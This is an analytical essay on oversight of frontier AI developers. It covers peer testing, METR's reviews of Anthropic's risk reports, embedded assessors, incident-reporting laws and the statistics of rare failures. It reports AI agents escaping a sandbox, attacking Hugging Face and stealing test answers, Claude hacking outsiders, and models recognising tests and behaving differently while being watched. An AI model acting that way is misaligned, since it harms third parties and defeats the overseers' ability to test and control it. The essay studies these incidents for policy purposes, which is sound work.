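The nearest thing to peer review among AI developers took place in early summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results in August.

Anthropic put four OpenAI models into staged situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with misuse or undermine human oversight. It judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well overall as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. All the models from both companies except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

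OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed the developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

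Each company learned something from tests that its own staff had not designed. But both warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, partly because each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. The exercise also tested only models and did not require anyone to explain a decision. Utah's child welfare reviewers learned most by asking a team why it had restrained a boy so often, which they would not have known to ask from testing the boy.

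Such questions could help after an accident. Calvin's list of complaints, reproduced by Mowshowitz, includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A root-cause analysis would also examine why the model exploited the misconfiguration and why nobody had noticed it. OpenAI's engineers would have been well qualified to raise these questions because their own agents had escaped that summer.

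### What outsiders found in Anthropic's risk reports

Auditors who check a company's claims usually know less about the work than a rival would, but they have no competing product to sell. Auditors have done most of the reviews of AI developers, and METR's reviews of Anthropic are the longest series.

The series began with METR (2025), a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) then reviewed the original and revised versions of a report on Opus 4.6. Another review, METR (2026), examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the same model automating research. The evidence included a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing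 answer as a negative one. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Nuclear operators must report such faults so that other plants can look for them.

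Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for the "low" rating on the grounds that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment that might remain.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

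Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

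The main reason for thinking the model safe is its limited capability, which would not apply to a much more capable successor. That successor could follow the same framework, pass similar tests and still be far more dangerous. Anthropic would then need the evidence about alignment and monitoring that METR found lacking.

Wider access led to a sharper disagreement in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's overall rating alone would not have shown this disagreement.

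### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside assessors access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoning. It has also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

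OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These agreements differ considerably from METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Six people for four months | Embedded staff for six weeks from early December |
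| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Agreed areas, with limits on talking to staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | The same, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

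Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the evaluators have no veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can require redactions. Anthropic used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. It said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they rested on redacted evidence.

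Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on that assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Outsiders now know the result, but they must trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

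OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the assessors. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, although OpenAI did not plan to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

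Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

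Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scope of the assessments was very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The first reports will show how often OpenAI agrees to such requests.

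Critics also question METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has disclosed these ties, and they do not necessarily disqualify it, since INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, borrowed many of its inspectors from the industry. But nuclear plants could not easily dismiss INPO, so Anthropic's freedom to dismiss its assessors is the more serious weakness.

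### Power, refusal and comparison

Three of the six conditions for experimentalist governance bear most directly on this design: dispersed power, a real cost of refusal and comparable units.

Power is reasonably dispersed among the leading developers, none of which can impose its framework on the others. It is much less balanced between a developer and its reviewers. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot order it to do anything. According to its August report, Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. The new threshold may be better, but a developer that can move a threshold by itself can end any argument about whether a model has crossed it. The Commission could prevent this in Europe by requiring a good explanation for each change.

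Developers that refuse face few consequences outside Europe. Those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge is not a penalty default. State laws require the largest developers to publish frameworks and, in Illinois from 2028, to undergo audits, but they let the companies choose the thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments could add pressure by buying AI only from audited developers, and insurers by deciding explicitly whether their policies cover AI risks. An insurer that charged unaudited companies more would serve the same function as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer.

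Developers look highly comparable at first. They train similar models on similar hardware and sell them for the same tasks. But METR's collection of frameworks shows how differently they define the same danger. These were four companies' thresholds for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction in late 2025:

| Developer | Whom the model would have to help | What counts as enough help |
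|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help with a known threat, beyond the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
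| Microsoft | Experts, for a new threat; moderately skilled people, for a known one | Meaningful help in developing and delivering it |

The same model could cross one of these thresholds and not another. If Anthropic announces that a model has crossed its threshold and Google makes no such announcement, the models, the tests or the wording of the thresholds may differ. A centre could solve much of this problem by requiring every developer to report a few common measures alongside its own.

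Common measures also help to interpret a company's figures about itself. Using Anthropic's own index of capabilities, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's data alone would not have revealed this difference. Anthropic's earlier models may have been more capable than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

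The most useful comparison so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In this pilot, one assessor studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. This gives a central body something close to the common review of different units that Utah's child welfare officials had. But participation was voluntary, and four companies are a small sample.

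### Developers are not nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the obvious model for peer review among developers, and Amodei's plan for embedded assessors borrows a similar idea from bank supervision. But AI developers differ greatly from nuclear operators, and some of these differences would remain even if every developer wanted to cooperate.

There are far fewer AI developers than nuclear plants. The United States had 104 power reactors in 2011, so an inspector could compare one plant with dozens of others. INPO could also share lessons without naming the plant, but if an AI bulletin described an escape at "a leading developer", most people in the industry would guess which one. With so few developers, all of them may also share a mistaken assumption, as the investment banks did.

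Rivalry is also stronger among AI developers than it was among utilities. As long as regulators controlled their revenue, most utilities lost little when another ran its plant better. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a few months' lead can be very valuable. In summer 2025, at about the time of the joint tests, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of use and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

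This rivalry makes secrecy harder to overcome. Anthropic redacted evidence from a nonprofit's report because competitors might use it, so it is unlikely to show the same evidence to a competitor's engineers. But some safety knowledge is less sensitive. OpenAI could explain how an agent got past its network restrictions, or why the job ran for more than two hours after the alarm, without revealing how it trains its models. Peer review could start with containment, monitoring and incident handling, and leave training methods to auditors bound by confidentiality.

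The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, could host peer reviews. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Forum does not inspect or grade its members as INPO does.

Competition law constrains AI developers in a way that it seldom constrained INPO. Rivals can generally share information about a security flaw, but if they agree to delay their products, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel. Developers may therefore avoid agreements that are needed after a dangerous result, such as a joint pause on a certain kind of training. A public centre reduces this risk if it runs the meetings, keeps prices and product plans out of them, and itself makes any decision to delay products. Governments could also pass a narrow exemption, though they would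 need to prevent companies from using it to keep out new competitors.

Finally, AI developers have a weaker interest than nuclear operators in preventing one another's accidents. Nuclear executives knew that one meltdown could close every plant in the country. After the attack on Hugging Face, NPR notes, worries about catastrophic risk captured public attention, and two rivals promised to let assessors examine them. So one company's failure puts pressure on the others, but it can also send them customers. And a threat to shut down the whole industry becomes less believable as more businesses depend on AI.

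### Can a test stay honest once developers know it?

All of this review relies on measurements. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that such measurements are not independent of the models they measure. They build on the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that once people know how they will be judged, they start to aim for the measure instead of its purpose. Volkswagen did this deliberately, with software that recognised an emissions test and cut the car's pollution until the test was over.

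Something similar can happen even when developers don't cheat. Suppose a model has a dangerous habit that a test catches 90 per cent of the time, and the developer keeps adjusting and retesting the model until a version passes. If none of the adjustments cures the habit and the test results are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty versions will pass is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent. A pass is then very little evidence that the habit is gone, even though the developer has followed its framework honestly.

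Running a test does not by itself change a model's weights, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models absorb the lessons of a test while taking it. The lessons enter a model when its developer trains it on the test questions or similar ones, or uses the scores to choose between versions. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, much as in the Volkswagen case but without any engineer planning it. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own risk assessment and notes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

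Their remedy is to keep checking the tests as well as the models. Every major evaluation should expire unless someone shows that it still measures the intended danger. Several evaluators with different incentives should use several measures, because a single score can hide a decline in one kind of safety behind an improvement in another. When a test stops working, regulators should find out why before they replace it, as the food authority did with its nut tests.

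The proposals for independent auditing answer much of the objection. In the example of the twenty versions, an auditor with a new test of equal quality would still have a 90 per cent chance of catching the habit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them against gaming. They also want auditors to examine training processes, internal use, staff interviews and records of decisions as well as test scores. Faking all of these is harder than passing one test. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

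They describe four levels of assurance and place the best existing assessments at the first. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, they recommend the first level for frontier developers in general. For the most advanced developers, they recommend the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word.

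Auditors can also become too lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one for accounting firms that audit American public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from a larger market for audits but would also come under that body's supervision.

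In peer review, developers can compare results only if they know what everyone measured, but an auditor's test works best if developers have never seen it. School examiners face the same problem and keep each paper secret until pupils have sat it. A centre could similarly publish its general methods at once and its test questions only after retiring them. Developers could then challenge a bad test, though only after it had counted for or against them.

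## Can a central body learn fast enough from scattered reports?

Hospitals, state agencies and AI developers each hold a different part of the evidence about a general-purpose model. Whichever of them serves as the local unit, the central body has to combine that evidence, find out what went wrong and get somebody to fix it, ideally before the developer replaces the model with a more capable one.

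### Why one register beats ten

Suppose a fault causes serious harm once per million uses of a model, and ten sectors each use the model 300,000 times a month. Suppose also that nobody investigates until one office has received reports of two similar cases, because a single case looks like bad luck or a user's mistake.

The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, independent events happen. If the expected number of events is λ, the chance of exactly k events is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/k!. The chance of at least two events is 1 minus the chances of none and of one, or 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 + λ). λ is 0.3 for one sector (300,000 divided by a million) and 3 for all ten together.

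| Who receives the reports | Calculation | Chance of seeing two or more cases in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One particular sector | 1 − e<sup>−0.3</sup> × 1.3 | 4% |
| At least one of ten separate sectors | 1 − 0.963<sup>10</sup> | 31% |
| One register for all ten sectors | 1 − e<sup>−3</sup> × 4 | 80% |

Even the 31 per cent figure overstates how well the separate registers work, because a regulator who happened to see two cases would fix the problem in her own sector and have no reason to warn the other nine.

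These odds assume that people report every case. If only one case in five reaches the pooled register, the expected number falls to 0.6 a month and the chance of seeing two falls to 12 per cent. That is a lower chance than ten separate registers would have if they received every case, and the centre would need five months of reports to have an 80 per cent chance again.

The central body will also see similar cases that coincide by chance. If it sorts reports into 1,000 types, and each type produces an unrelated case about once every ten months, around five types a month will show two or more cases with no common fault behind them. Staff have to check these too. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count how to sort incident reports by urgency among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for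 years.

### What a clean record is worth

A register with no cases is harder to interpret than one with two. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of n uses without any harm is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper limit on the true rate at 95 per cent confidence after n uses without harm. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So 300,000 uses without harm in one sector do not rule out a rate of one in 100,000, ten times the rate of the fault in the example. Three million uses without harm across all ten sectors lower the limit to one in a million.

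*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example of misplaced comfort. Its nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986 helped engineers to neglect safety warnings. The rule of three is only rough for such small numbers, but the exact calculation shows that after nine successful flights the risk per flight could still have been as high as 28 per cent. Counting all 24 earlier flights by the shuttle fleet reduces this to 12 per cent, which is still alarming. The near misses on several of those flights, when hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, were more informative than the successes, but a register that recorded only disasters would have left them out.

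For AI, the count also has to start again whenever a developer changes the model substantially. At three million uses a month, ruling out a fault as rare as one in 100 million would take 100 months of fault-free use, and developers replace their models far sooner. The largest developers have many more uses to count, so they could reach such numbers quickly, but they have difficulty recognising harm. A developer can see that someone asked a chatbot about the dose of a medicine, but not what happened to the patient.

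### Ten sectors are not ten tests

Pooling reports works in the example because all ten sectors use the same model, so a single fault produces every case. For the same reason, clean results from all ten sectors are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each sector runs a trial of the model, all ten trials will miss a flaw that appears only in conversations longer than any they included.

Statisticians adjust for this by calculating how many independent trials the evidence is equivalent to:

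n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of trials and r is the correlation between the results of any two trials, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With r at 0.5, ten trials count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred trials would count as 1.98, and no number of trials could count as more than two. If r were 0.1, ten trials would count as 5.3. The value for hospitals and banks is unknown, but it is surely not zero.

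A centre would therefore learn more from one trial of a different design than from ninety repetitions of the same one. It could ask one sector to test long conversations, another to test languages other than English, and another to try a different developer's model. Even models from different developers share many errors, though. Experimentalist governance has an advantage over a uniform rule because its local units are supposed to do things differently, but it loses that advantage if they all buy the same model and copy the same test.

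### What developers have to report

The legal duties to report are new, and they differ in what they cover and how fast developers must act.

| | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
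| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Voluntary databases | Anyone | Whatever the editors accept | None | The public |

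The European Commission has published a template for reports under Article 55. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little more willing to report. The Code of Practice adds deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

Lawyers disagree about which events developers must report. The Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies have complained about this. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that breaks into a company's servers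 and copies some files has caused serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face but that developers may not have to report future incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack anyway, so nobody needed to settle the question, but a developer that doesn't want to report an incident could use the ambiguity to justify staying silent.

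Another gap in the Commission's draft guidance on reporting, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* notes, is that it assumes one system fails on one occasion and causes one harm. Harms that build up from many small events, or from several agents reacting to one another, do not fit this description. These are two of the cross-domain risks for which a pooled register would be most useful.

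California, New York and Illinois set a higher threshold for reporting, and all three define a critical safety incident in identical terms, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). If no harm has occurred, the definition covers only cases where a model deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, and where the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

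Arnold and Llerena apply these conditions to the Hugging Face attack. The agents stole the answers to a test, which might count as deceiving OpenAI, or they might have used every means available without trying to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company, so that condition is arguably met. But the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it is hard to show that it raised the risk of a catastrophe. A company must usually investigate before it can answer such questions, but the purpose of a reporting duty is to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, such as an unexpected behaviour, a new skill in hacking or biology, or a safeguard that failed.

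California has one reporting channel that does not depend on harm occurring first. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports. The summaries could give the state early notice of trouble with models that the public has never used, but only if developers have made such assessments.

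Voluntary databases cover a wider range of incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw heavily on news coverage, so they tend to record what journalists find interesting. A famous chatbot's blunder appears several times, while a little-noticed error in an insurer's claims system may never appear. These databases can show what kinds of harm exist, but they are a poor guide to how common each is. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* summarises a proposal for an American system and lists harms as different as a $25.6 million fraud and the accidental deletion of a company's whole codebase. The police would hear about the fraud, but it is unclear which authority would hear about the deletion.

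### From a report to a remedy

An incident report is only the start of a root-cause analysis. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a California report must include four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena write that an investigator of the Hugging Face attack would need to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the agents had been told to do and what pressure they were under, how their safeguards differed from those on public models, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. A California report would not have to include any of this.

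So far, the companies do most of the analysis themselves, sometimes with outside help. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026, about six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Official findings will take longer, since California's first yearly totals are not due until 2027.

Somebody must also act on what the investigators find. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but it does not regulate AI developers. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will stay with state agencies that can do little with them. They also find it odd that some state laws restrict sharing information about internal use, which national security officials would most want to see.

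American aviation separates investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes, so it has no past regulatory decisions of its own to defend. The Department of Transportation can order changes and must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days. No American agency has a comparable duty to respond to findings about AI.

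The EU's AI Office comes closest to having all the necessary powers, since it receives reports, can demand more information and can order a developer to act. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

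On 6 December, nearly five months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

### A yearly review of models that improve every few months

Five months is quick for a regulator, but AI models can change a great deal in that time. METR tracks their progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

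If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they double about 3.3 times a year (12 ÷ 3.6) and grow about tenfold (2<sup>3.3</sup> ≈ 10). The table shows how much they would grow between reviews at this pace and at the slower pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

| Time between reviews | Growth if the doubling time is 3.6 months | Growth if it is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
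| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |

Most of the experimentalist regimes that worked had slow review cycles. Utah reviewed each region's child welfare cases once a year, and European countries revise their river plans every six years. Illinois will audit AI developers yearly from 2028. If AI keeps improving at its current pace, by the time legislators read an audit of last year's models, the models in use will be able to manage tasks ten times as long.

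The figures are less exact than they look. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. It had then timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take them. A time horizon ten times as long also does not make a model ten times as dangerous.

Some lessons last longer than others. A test score or a capability threshold may be out of date within months. But a monitoring alarm is of little use if the job keeps running for two and a half hours afterwards, and that lesson will apply to the next model and probably the one after. A centre with a slow cycle should concentrate on lessons about containment, monitoring and responsibility, and leave judgements about particular models to people who can test them every few weeks.

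The centre can also warn people before it has decided who was at fault. American nuclear regulators circulate notices about a faulty part while the investigation continues. An AI centre could do the same within days of a report, for instance by telling every developer to check whether its agents can reach the internet through a tool that should be closed to them. If it waited for a formal investigation to end, the warning would arrive after the next generation of models. The Commission took almost three months just to ask its questions about the summer's incidents. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown about two and a half times in the five months to December.

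Faster testing will not close the gap by itself, because tests can miss problems however often people run them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which concluded that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", partly because models can now tell a test from real use. Models also solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Incident reports from real use therefore matter more as tests get weaker, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong.

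### What international bodies can pool

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the broadest attempt to combine what researchers know about general-purpose AI. Experts from many countries review the published evidence on what it can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in between because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

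The report can only be as good as the evidence companies release. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a transparency index on which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025. No major developer had adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorization.

Their own proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, but a centre could adopt it for developers' reports. Researchers would publish the evidence for a safety claim wherever possible. Where publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine the evidence and publish a summary. If even the panel could not see the evidence, the researchers could describe their findings but not use them to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This would stop a centre from giving a company's unsupported assurance the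 same weight as a result that outsiders have checked. Outside checks would not remove all doubt, since much of the evidence that METR saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, even for people with full access.

The international network of AI safety institutes does some testing of its own. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Members have tested the same models in different languages and compared their methods, which is a good way to make trials less alike and so increase the number of independent trials they are equivalent to. But the network cannot demand information from developers or require members to act on results, so it is closer to a group of cooperating laboratories than to the central body of an experimentalist regime.

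Incident reports rarely cross borders. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so the AI Office could pass what it learns to American or British officials. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has argued that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. According to Uuk, the EU is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. In a letter, a group of campaigners and researchers has urged European leaders to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada proposed. They also complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check. A new international board would have the same weakness if it only collected those declarations.

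### Rules whose purpose is to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that regulators, who are often told to wait for better evidence before acting, should treat missing evidence as a reason to pass process rules and possibly a reason to delay substantive ones. Process rules govern how a developer works, for example by requiring it to keep records, assess risks or report incidents. Substantive rules limit what the developer may do with a system, such as releasing it for a certain use. A country that isn't sure how dangerous a model is might reasonably hesitate to ban it, but the same uncertainty makes a duty to report more useful.

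Waiting also favours some conclusions over others, because the available evidence is biased. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Harms that are easy to measure get more research than subtle ones, and companies with a stake in the outcome fund much of the research. Casper and colleagues compare this with tobacco and fossil fuels, whose defenders spent decades calling for more research.

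Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers commonly advise staff not to write down dangers they notice, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A duty to document gives companies a reason to keep records, since a missing record becomes an offence in itself. If courts and the public can examine the records, a developer also has a reason to make sure they describe sensible precautions.

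Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures, including registering models, assessing risks internally and through outsiders, planning how to shut a model down, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. One measure is close to the core idea of experimentalism. A court would compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, and a company well behind the others would have to explain why. None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025 (Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States) had this measure.

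Some consider the cost of process rules small, since the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is reasonable for companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The central body is more likely to be short of people who can read the documents and see what is wrong with them. A short form takes everyone less work, but it may give a regulator little information, as California's four items show. Arnold and Llerena suggest anonymous and combined reports to encourage openness, but these also limit what a regulator can learn, because an investigator cannot trace the cause of an incident from combined figures.

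California has come closest to testing the argument. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe as a way to generate that evidence. In November 2026 the state's experts recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and independent testing, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. Evidence changed the state's policy within about a year. But the public learned of the best known of those incidents because the victim noticed the break-in and OpenAI chose to explain it, not because SB 53 required a report.

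## What has to be decided centrally before harm occurs?

Incident reports help a central body learn from harm that has already happened or nearly happened, so they may come too late for a harm that must not happen even once.

### The case against learning from disasters

Experimentalists accept that people can learn by trial only if they survive their errors and can still correct them. The objection is that some AI failures may be irreversible, or may spread everywhere before anyone can stop them. If so, nobody should use trial and error to make decisions that could lead to such failures.

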